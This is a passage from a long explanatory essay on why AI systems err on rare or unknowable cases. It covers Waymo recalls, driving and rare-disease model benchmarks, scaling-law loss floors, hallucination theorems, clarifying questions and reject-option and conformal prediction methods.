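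Engineers can also use a simulator to make a known danger more common, then adjust the results to reflect how often it really occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car once in 100,000 miles of real driving, and a simulator makes this happen once in every 100. Each crash that results counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the software has 50 such crashes in 10,000 simulated miles, they count as 0.05 crashes, so the estimated real rate is five per million miles. Measuring that rate on the road would take millions of miles.

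The correction works only for events the simulator can produce, so a simulated crash rate can look excellent because the simulator lacks the surprises that the long-tail argument is about.

### From barriers to closed lanes

Many of the failures that worried regulators injured nobody, so they barely affect the crash rates. They appear instead in recall filings. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls usually lead to a software update.

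| Recall filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Events behind the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | At least seven low-speed crashes |
| December 2025 | Moved off before a school bus had finished its stop | Fleet with the older software | Repeated illegal passes |
| April 2026 | Drove into flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Severe weather in San Antonio |
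| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries |

The barrier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered cars running software older than a November 2024 release. The older software sometimes missed thin or partly stationary objects, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo had updated every car by late December 2024, months before it filed the recall. None of the later recalls in the table involves chains or gates, so this repair may have lasted.

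The school-bus repair is more doubtful. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and then drove on too early. The same passage mentions features Waymo had added to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that two sensible rules may have conflicted. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

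NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a different problem, in which a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* traces the recall to a storm in San Antonio, where a car entered a flooded road. NHTSA notes that by 20 April Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair.

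The freeway problems began in the same month. The Washington Times (2026) lists one entry into a closed construction zone near Phoenix on 11 April, five more on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

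NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why Waymo's software could let a vehicle drive into a freeway construction zone: it failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A better detector would help with the first problem but not the second. According to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

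On 4 July, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As the crowd tried to go home, Waymo's cars blocked junctions and trapped some people behind them for over three hours. At least two drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those cars caught fire, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*.

The freeway failures returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that, at about the same time, tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard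 to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and on 19 November filed the closed-lane recall, along with the recall for the police-signal crash. Apart from keeping its cars off freeways, it had no fix yet for the closed-lane failures.

### Bad luck or a defect

Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the companies developing driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) had recorded several cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", and that a car has a "functional insufficiency" if it can't deal with them. Engineers use that phrase when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough.

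Whether a failure is called an edge case or a defect affects who has to act. An edge case, in the everyday sense of a freak event that nobody could have planned for, looks like bad luck, and the developer can promise to learn from it. But according to NBC Washington, American law requires a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety to notify the government and the vehicles' owners, even if it has already fixed the problem. That is why Waymo had to recall cars for barrier crashes months after repairing them.

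Morrison's letter does not create a new rule. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight in Mondaq (2026), the letter threatens enforcement but names no company and sets no performance standard. A bill introduced in Congress would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency workers.

The letter contains no figures on how often cars meet emergency scenes, but the claim that they are not rare is easy to defend for a fleet. If a car meets one every million miles on average, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait about a century for one, while a fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet about four a week.

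Even a truly rare event can reveal a defect if the developer should have prepared for it. Flares and cones exist so that drivers will know what to do at an accident unlike any they have seen, and the Fourth of July is on the same date every year. Calling these failures edge cases may be technically accurate if the training data contained too few such events, but it is a poor excuse.

Other accidents would be harder to classify. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. The SUV may have hidden her from the car until it was too late. Training can't change that, but a car can drive more slowly past a parked vehicle that might hide a child. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety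 Board were still investigating.

### Counting failures without miles

The list of failures has grown, but that alone doesn't show that the cars have stopped improving. Entrepreneur reports that the fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars. If each car drives as far as before, there will be five times as many failures at the same failure rate per mile, and two and a half times as many even if the rate has halved.

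The school-bus inquiry shows that counts of violations can mislead. Suppose the cars broke the law ten times in ten million miles before the update, and the update halved the rate. They would then break it 20 times over the next 40 million miles. Two thirds of all the violations would have come after the update, even though it prevented half of those that would otherwise have happened in that period. The update would still be a poor repair, since the violations were supposed to stop altogether.

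The freeway record allows a rougher comparison. The cars entered closed construction zones 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after the June update. If they drove the same freeway distance per day in both periods, the rate per mile fell by about a fifth. If the daily distance doubled, the rate fell by about 60%. We would need the freeway mileage to tell which estimate is closer.

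The counts of 13 and 11 may overstate the number of separate events, because cars with identical software tend to make identical mistakes. The seven entries on 18 May may all have happened at one badly marked closure. Twelve of the 13 spring entries fell on two days, so the spring record may contain as few as three separate events, which is far too few to measure an improvement of a fifth.

The freeway record does show that the problem came back, possibly twice. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a chronology in which Waymo's safety committee had already restricted freeway driving once, until the company improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. The seven Bay Area entries come next, followed by the June update and then the 11 autumn entries.

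This looks like an incomplete repair rather than a long tail of new situations. Roadworks are among the most common hazards on a freeway, and Waymo had known about this one since April. The autumn closures may have had signs or layouts that the cars had not encountered before, but if every new arrangement of cones counts as a new kind of situation, the number of kinds has no limit and the long-tail argument becomes true by definition. However, the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. If most of the autumn entries involved the newer cars, the June update may have worked on the older ones.

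Several of the failures also resemble each other. The cars slowed for the flood and then drove into it, and they stopped for the school bus and then moved off. In the police-signal crash, the car stopped as ordered and later drove on. In each case the software apparently detected the hazard but gave it too little weight or stopped accounting for it too soon. If these failures share a cause, they belong to one of the large groups that a single general repair could cover, and repairing them one at a time is the wrong approach. This is only an inference from short descriptions in filings and news reports, and it doesn't fit the barrier crashes, where the software missed the objects.

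Recalls are also a biased sample, because a company is much more likely to file one for a failure that keeps happening than for something strange that happened once. The list would therefore consist mostly of ordinary, repeated failures even if the cars were also meeting a steady stream of unique ones. Hogan thinks they are, writing that there are "a million more what-ifs" in the social side of driving, such as a stranger waving a car through a red light. The public record cannot show whether he is right about the number. He also expects developers to solve these problems as they come up, but the record raises doubts about that, since at least one problem came back after it was fixed.

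### The figures that would decide it

Two rates would settle much of this: first-time failures per million miles and repeat failures per million miles. The three explanations predict different results.

| If this is true | First-time failures per million miles | Repeats after a repair, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Rare situations are running out | Fall steeply | Close to zero |
| The tail is very long | Hardly fall | Close to zero |
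| Repairs are incomplete | May fall or stay level | Stay high |

Someone would have to define the categories of failure before counting. Waymo's 11 failures in the autumn were of a new kind if "closed freeway lane" is a different category from "construction zone", and repeats if it is the same one. The company filed separate recalls, but California's regulator called the incursions "recurring". The rates should also be separate for freeways and surface streets, and for each generation of the system, because a move to new roads can produce a burst of first-time failures unrelated to how well the cars learn.

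American crash reports cannot supply these rates because they cover only crashes, and none of the autumn entries into closed lanes involved a collision. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that federal monitoring is inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars. Operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

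With good data, a developer could use the rule of three to work out how many miles of driving are needed to test a repair. Suppose cars entered closed lanes once per million freeway miles before an update. Three million miles without another such error would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had not risen. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level would take 30 million. For a failure that happened once in ten million miles, showing the same improvement would take 300 million miles without a repeat, more than Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026. A developer can repair a failure that rare, but would have to rely on simulation and staged tests for evidence that the repair works.

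## Do larger, more general models escape these limits?

The long-tail argument assumes that a driving system learns about roads mainly from driving. Large language models learn from a huge body of text, and vision-language models learn from images as well. Their training data may include a news report about a rolling roadblock even if no test car has ever filmed one. Supporters of scale argue that such a model can therefore work out what to do in situations that its task-specific data doesn't cover.

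A better model can remove some errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds the single D. V3's mistake was learning error, because the question contained everything needed to answer it.

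They also asked V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. More reasoning would not have helped, because a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name.

### Rare scenes on German roads

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested general and specialised models on unusual driving scenes. They recorded 1,000 nine-second scenes in south-west Germany over two years and kept 400 for testing. The scenes included roadworks, accidents, closed roads, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. Each model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "turn right", and had to plan the next five seconds.

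A plan scored 10 for matching an expert's driving, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable manoeuvre that ignored the instruction, and 0 for a crash. The table also gives the average distance between the planned path and the expert's.

| Model | Type | Average score | Distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Driving, no reasoning | 3.29 | 10.9 m |
| DMAD | Driving, no reasoning | 3.52 | 10.0 m |
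| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 3.57 | 8.4 m |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 4.05 | 4.0 m |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 4.18 | 4.3 m |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 3.13 | 22.1 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 5.06 | 2.5 m |

The general models did better than the older driving planners, although nobody had trained them to drive and they saw only one image from the front camera. This supports the case for broad training. But the best specialised model clearly outscored them, and every average score was low. A plan that matches none of the reference paths gets 3.5 by default, so Haiku's 3.57 is hardly evidence of skill. The test also doesn't simulate how other drivers would react.

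It is less clear that reasoning about the scene produced the gains. The actions in the written reasoning differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path, the model's score hardly changed (5.10 without the reasoning and 5.06 with it). For eight of the ten reasoning models, including all three general ones, a simple program that carried out the stated actions scored higher than the model's own path. These models could often describe a sensible response to a rare scene but could not reliably turn it into steering and braking.

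The gap is larger in simulated tests of rare events. *BLUE* (2026) reports that a vision-language driving model succeeded in 59% of unfamiliar scenarios, such as animals crossing or a fully blocked road. A rule-based planner given the exact state of the simulated world succeeded in 95%, so nearly all the scenarios were solvable. However, the comparison doesn't separate the model's errors in perception from its errors in planning.

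### Rare diseases

Rare diseases are a good test of breadth because medical literature describes thousands of conditions that most doctors never see. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with Exomiser, a specialised program that compares patients with profiles of known diseases, on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. The models and Exomiser received the same list of each patient's symptoms and test findings.

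Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The three language models built for medicine did worse than all the general ones. However, o1-preview dates from 2024, so newer models may perform differently. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) finds that Exomiser also does worse on rarer diseases, ranking the correct gene first for 21.2% of patients with less rare diseases and 13.3% of those with ultra-rare ones.

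Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, report better results from a language model trained specifically for the task. Their model, RaDaR, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 49,170 real case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. On the cases from Reese and colleagues, its five suggestions included the correct diagnosis 48.2% of the time, which Chen and colleagues say is better than Exomiser. That lead may depend on the scoring, because in Reese and colleagues' own test, Exomiser had the correct diagnosis in its top three 46.3% of the time and in its top ten 58.5%, so its top-five figure is somewhere between the two.

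On full patient records from a Beijing hospital, RaDaR's five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times the size of RaDaR. RaDaR's extra training on rare cases seems to have helped most with the rarest diseases. In a separate test on early, vague symptoms, it led the next-best model by about one percentage point for diseases that affect one to five people in 10,000, and by 6.9 points for those that affect one in a million.

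The model's input mattered more than its size. When Chen and colleagues replaced the hospital's full records with lists of standard symptom terms, RaDaR's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 35.1%. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, but they also found that the lists contained mistakes and left out important details. Exomiser, in turn, did better with more information. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier test in which it also received DNA data and ranked the correct gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 patients. Those were different patients, all with a confirmed genetic diagnosis, so the gain over 35.5% is only a rough estimate of how much the DNA data helped.

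### The loss that remains at any size

Scaling laws provide the best-known argument that size has a limit. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced the most widely used version, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

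Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but the constant E remains.

Researchers have since disputed the fitted values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published numbers. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the data and gets a constant of 1.91 or 1.89, depending on whether the fit uses the loss or its logarithm.

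With N in millions and D in billions, the first of these fits is

L = 1.905 + 4.001/N<sup>0.351</sup> + 1.051/D<sup>0.459</sup>

A model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, has a predicted loss of 2.52. Making both numbers a hundred times larger takes about 10,000 times as much computing and lowers the predicted loss to 2.01. The constant part of the loss stays at 1.905, while the rest falls from 0.62 to 0.10.

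The second figure relies on extrapolation, because the fit used only training runs of fewer than 10<sup>21</sup> calculations and the larger model would need about 10<sup>24</sup>. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in computing grows. The constant depends even more on extrapolation, since it describes a model of infinite size. As *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) explains, it is also one of five numbers that researchers must estimate together, so a fit with a slightly different exponent can have a different constant. The evidence that loss falls ever more slowly is strong, but its exact lower limit is uncertain.

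### Why the constant is not an error rate

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose a sentence begins "She put the cup on the" and ten words could follow with equal probability. The best possible model gives each a probability of 1/10, so its loss on that word is log 10, or about 2.3, but a model that writes any of the ten has made no mistake. A constant of 1.905 represents about as much uncertainty as a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens. Most of that uncertainty probably reflects the many ways people can continue a sentence.

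A model's loss can also be very close to the floor while the model still gets facts wrong. Suppose one token in 10,000 states somebody's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It would get nearly every birthday wrong, but its loss of log 365, or 5.9, on each of those tokens would add only 0.0006 to the average.

The floor also depends on the text and on how much of it the model can read. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) points out that estimates of the randomness of text vary greatly from one text to another, so no single floor applies to all language. *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English* analysed two books and suggested that the average uncertainty per letter falls towards zero as the passage gets longer. Its calculations covered passages of at most 26 letters, so this is also a long extrapolation, but it fits the general rule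 that a longer input can have a lower floor. The constant may also include error that models of this type would never remove. Only one of the two schools described earlier would call that error aleatoric.

### Facts that appear only once

The argument by Kalai and colleagues deals directly with false statements, which researchers call hallucinations when they sound plausible. It concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text (pretraining) but have had no further training to make them useful or truthful.

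The simplest version involves facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday, so the Bayes error is zero, as it is for a corner case with one clear answer. But a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to have seen each one.

Suppose a tiny training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about people who each appear only once, in an obituary. Those last two statements make up 20% of the set. A method devised by Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often the next question will be about somebody who does not appear in the set at all.

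To see why it works, take a fact that makes up a share p of all such statements. With N training statements, its expected contribution to the once-seen share is

p(1 − p)<sup>N−1</sup>

The chance that it never appears in training and then comes up in the next question is

p(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

These are almost equal for a rare fact, and summing them over all facts gives the estimate. This is also why once-seen and unseen subgroups each made up about 17% of cases in Feldman's example.

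If 20% of questions are about people missing from the data, a model that always names a date will guess right on about 1 in 365 of those questions. Its expected errors on them will make up about 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9% of all questions. The people who appear once in the data are used only to estimate how many people are missing.

Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues allows for this. With at least 99% probability,

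error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the once-seen share, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 20%, ten million training statements and δ = 0, the error is at least 15.3%. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 90% and the bound gives no information.

Calibration matters because it stops a model from avoiding errors by rarely stating facts such as birthdays. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each kind of statement occurs in the text. If the miscalibration δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so pretraining tends to make δ small. A base model therefore states birthdays about as often as people do, whether or not it has seen the right date.

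More text lowers the share of facts seen only once, but perhaps slowly. *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English* reports that in Grimm's fairy tales, the number of different words grows in proportion to text length to the power 0.46. By that rule, each tenfold increase in length cuts the rate of new words by about 71%, but the rate never reaches zero. If facts behave like words, larger training sets will keep reducing these errors without eliminating them.

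### Whether such errors are inevitable

Several papers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, made the argument about facts seen only once in training, but did not let the model answer "I don't know". Kirchhof and colleagues cite it, among other work, when they write that nobody can expect language models to stop making things up.

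The 2025 paper limits the claim to base models. As a counterexample to a broader claim, Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the program is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Training after pretraining can move a language model toward this behavior, although most benchmarks discourage it by giving no credit for "I don't know".

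The counterexample seems to refute the claim that false statements are unavoidable. But a model that declines all questions about missing birthdays has no more information than one that guesses. It avoids the wrong answers that guessing would give to 19.9% of the questions, but leaves about 20% unanswered.

*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused claims, that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate and that it must do so at a particular rate. The earlier theorem puts the rate near the share of facts missing from the training data, with an error term. Without an extra assumption, that term grows with the training set until the bound no longer constrains the rate. In the 2025 theorem for birthdays, the corresponding term shrinks as the data grow, but the theorem assumes that every answer is random and unrelated to the others. Many real facts are partly predictable. For example,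 a person's first language is easy to guess from their birthplace. For such facts, the share seen only once in training would overstate the error.

A model can also fail even when the input determines the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which may take more computation than any system could perform. Only one answer is correct, so the Bayes error is zero, but a larger model would not help in practice.

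### When the prompt leaves something out

A user's unstated intention is a hidden cause, like the country in the question about the Harry Potter film. Suppose that 60% of people who type "convert this to dollars" want American dollars, 40% want Canadian dollars, and nothing in the conversation shows which. The best single answer, American dollars, is wrong for 40% of them, however large the model is. Asking which currency they mean can reduce the minimum error to zero.

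In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions help. They took 100 tasks that require a model to choose and use software tools, and deleted one or two important details from each task's instructions. The models either had to work without those details or could question a simulated user, played by a language model that had the original instructions. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

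| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, could ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The fall from 100% to 47% exaggerates the problem in ordinary use. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model had already solved with full instructions, and in earlier trials models had failed every attempt at half of the shortened versions. The 31-point gain from asking questions is better evidence because it comes from comparing the same shortened instructions with and without questions. But a real user might not know the answer or might be away from the keyboard.

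Asking did not recover everything, partly because the models often failed to ask or asked badly. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Those tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, whose faulty tests may also have affected the scores. Pu and colleagues found that a vague detail could be worse than a missing one. When the instructions mentioned "the file" without naming it, models often confidently picked one, but they noticed more easily when the detail was missing entirely.

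Other work suggests that the choice of question matters more than the number. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about details that were relevant to a programming task and that a user was likely to know. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by about 15 points when the goal is unclear and by 8 when the background is unclear, but it did not measure these gains in real conversations.

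The experiment by Pu and colleagues covers instructions with missing details, not those with several valid readings, such as the request for dollars. The same logic should apply to both, but a second reading may be harder for a model to detect than a missing detail.

### How much scale can do for each source

Scale should help most with corner cases, because errors on them are learning errors. Results on the German driving scenes give this modest support. But RaDaR outperformed a model 20 times larger, which suggests that adding examples of rare cases can help more than adding parameters. When a fact follows no pattern, broader training data helps only if it contains that fact.

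When the input is noisy, a larger model can make better use of the information that remains. Suppose a speech recogniser writes "my son is fifty and starts secondary school in September". A model that has learned about schools can infer that the speaker probably said "fifteen". That knowledge doesn't help with "I owe him fifty pounds", because fifteen pounds is also plausible. In the two-signal example, no model of any size can achieve an error rate below 15.9% from one noisy reading.

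Broader training data may help with a hidden cause if it contains the missing information. The pneumonia records did not show how dangerous the disease is for asthmatics without intensive care, but medical textbooks do. A model trained on both might have flagged the rule that asthma lowers the risk as doubtful, though nobody tested this on that project. But no model could have learned from any amount of training text that Bella's father would later die, when she was nine.

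## What a system can do when it cannot know the answer

No model can tell which of the bank's two identical applicants will default, but the bank still has to process both applications. It can guess and accept some wrong answers, pass doubtful applications to a loan officer, or decide in advance not to use its software for certain kinds of loan. The bank has to choose now, even if better inputs one day remove much of this error.

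### When declining costs less than guessing

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. The average cost of giving the likeliest label is the chance that it is wrong. The system should therefore decline when that chance is at least c, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes in terms of the likeliest label's probability:

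max<sub>y</sub> P(Y = y | X = x) ≤ 1 − c

Here is the rule applied to patterns A and B from the first worked example, with declining at a cost of 0.3.

| Pattern | Share of cases | Cost of answering | Cost of declining | Better choice | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.05 | 0.3 | Answer "yes" | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| B | 20% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Decline | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
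| Both | 100% | | | | 0.10 |

If the system always answered, its average loss would be 0.12, which is the Bayes error. Declining on B lowers it to 0.10. With two labels, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so declining is never worthwhile if the loss for declining is more than 0.5.

The penalty for declining has to include the mistakes of whoever takes over. If the loan officer sees only the same form, the officer will be wrong on at least 40% of B, like the classifier. The penalty is then at least 0.4 plus an amount for the officer's time, and the system might as well answer. Handing a case to a person lowers the minimum error only if the person has information that the model lacks, or can get it by asking.

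Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if declining costs 0.2, it makes no difference whether the likelier of two labels has a probability of 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%. Errors matter when they move an estimate across the threshold. If a model estimated the probability of "no" in pattern B at 75% instead of the true 60%, it would answer because the expected cost would appear to be 0.25, but the average cost would be 0.4. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

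### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, and the user chooses how often the set should contain the right one. The method needs a score for how strange a case looks with a given label, such as the gap between that label and a model's prediction. It tries each label on the new case and compares the resulting score with those of past cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to decline to answer.

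Suppose a clinic has 99 past scans with known diagnoses and receives one more. If the new scan is labelled "healthy", 40 of the 100 scans, including the new one, are at least as strange as it is. If it is labelled "tumour", only three are. These shares, 0.40 and 0.03, are p-values. The clinic keeps every label whose p-value is above ε, the error rate it is willing to accept. At ε = 5%, it keeps only "healthy". At 1% it keeps both labels, and at 50% it keeps neither.

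The method works because the new scan, with its true label, is one of 100 similar cases. When the clinic ranks these cases by strangeness, the new scan is equally likely to take any rank, so it is among the five strangest 5% of the time. The set therefore misses the true label at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce larger and less useful sets.

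The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases, including the new one, is equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for scans from one hospital over a short period. It fails if the clinic buys a different scanner or starts to see different patients.

A 95% guarantee also doesn't mean that 95% of single answers are right. With two possible labels, a set containing both is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so

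error rate of single answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single answers

If ε is 5%, no sets are empty and 60% contain both labels, then all the errors fall on the remaining 40% of cases, so 12.5% of the single answers are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues write that several earlier papers used the wrong rate. They add that a developer who reuses one collection of past cases needs a further correction, because that collection may be unrepresentative by chance.

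The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the prediction sets can be much less reliable for a rare group. In the X-ray test set described earlier, 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs had a chest drain. Suppose the prediction sets contained the right answer for 97.5% of those patients but only 60% of the patients without a drain. The average for collapsed lungs would be the guaranteed 90%, but the sets would omit the right answer for 40% of the untreated patients, who most need the system to be right. If a group made up 1% of cases, the sets could omit the right answer for everyone in it and still include the right answer in 90% of cases overall.

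Developers can run the method separately for each group, but only if they know that the group exists and have enough examples of it, which is impossible for a kind of situation that nobody has seen. With n past cases from a group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A label can be ruled out at ε = 5% only if its p-value is 0.05 or less, which requires at least 19 past cases. With fewer, every set contains every label, so the guarantee still holds but the sets are uninformative.

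### Why corner cases are the hardest to notice

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a system to decline to answer. Two labels may be plausible because the classes overlap (ambiguity), or no label may be plausible because the input is unlike the training data (novelty). Noise and hidden causes mostly produce ambiguity, while corner cases mostly produce novelty.

Calibrated probabilities deal well with ambiguity that was already present in the training data. A model can learn that 40% of pattern B cases turn out to be "yes" without learning why. In the two-signal example, readings near zero came from both signals in training, so a good model gives uncertain predictions for them. If the penalty for declining to answer is 0.3, the model should decline for readings between −0.42 and 0.42, about a fifth of the total. This reduces the average penalty from 0.159 to 0.139.

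This stops working if the hidden cause becomes more common, as it did at the second hospital in the earlier example. The inputs look the same there, so nothing prompts the model to decline.

A new kind of input can cause errors even if nothing else changes. Suppose the sensor in the two-signal example returns 10. That is nine standard deviations above +1, so a broken sensor is a far better explanation than noise, but the earlier formula, 1/(1 + e<sup>−2x</sup>), gives a 99.9999998% chance of +1. The formula allows only for +1 and −1, and a reading of 10 is far more likely with +1 than with −1.

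Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, doesn't help much. It divides the model's score (here 2x) by a constant before converting it into a probability. No constant can make the probability at a reading of 10 lower than at 2, an ordinary reading. Dividing by 2, for example, lowers the probability at 10 only to 99.995%, but lowers it at 2 from 98% to 88%.

Heiss and colleagues describe the same failure in modern neural networks, which they say tend to stay overconfident far from their training data even after calibration. In an artificial example from 2026, a group of networks learned the right probabilities where data were plentiful. Outside that range they disagreed more, but not enough, so their combined answer was still too confident. A single correction applied to all inputs could not fix this, because the group was also slightly underconfident on familiar ones.

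The JUCAL method fits two constants, one for the networks' individual confidence and one for the disagreement between them. On six text-classification tasks, it reduced a standard loss by up to 15% and the size of the answer sets by up to 20% for the same coverage. These gains were measured on test cases from the same six tasks, so they are weaker evidence about inputs unlike anything in the data, where nobody can check the amount of disagreement in advance.

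Language models can be overconfident too, as DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays showed, but that narrow test doesn't give a general rate of overconfidence.

Conformal prediction can flag a novel input by returning an empty set of labels, but whether it does depends on how strangeness is scored. If the score is the distance from the typical reading for a label, a reading of 10 is strange under either label, and the set is empty. If the score is based on the model's probability, the same reading looks like a very clear case of +1. The guarantee holds with either score because readings of 10 almost never occur among the cases it covers.

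### Deciding in advance where a system may work

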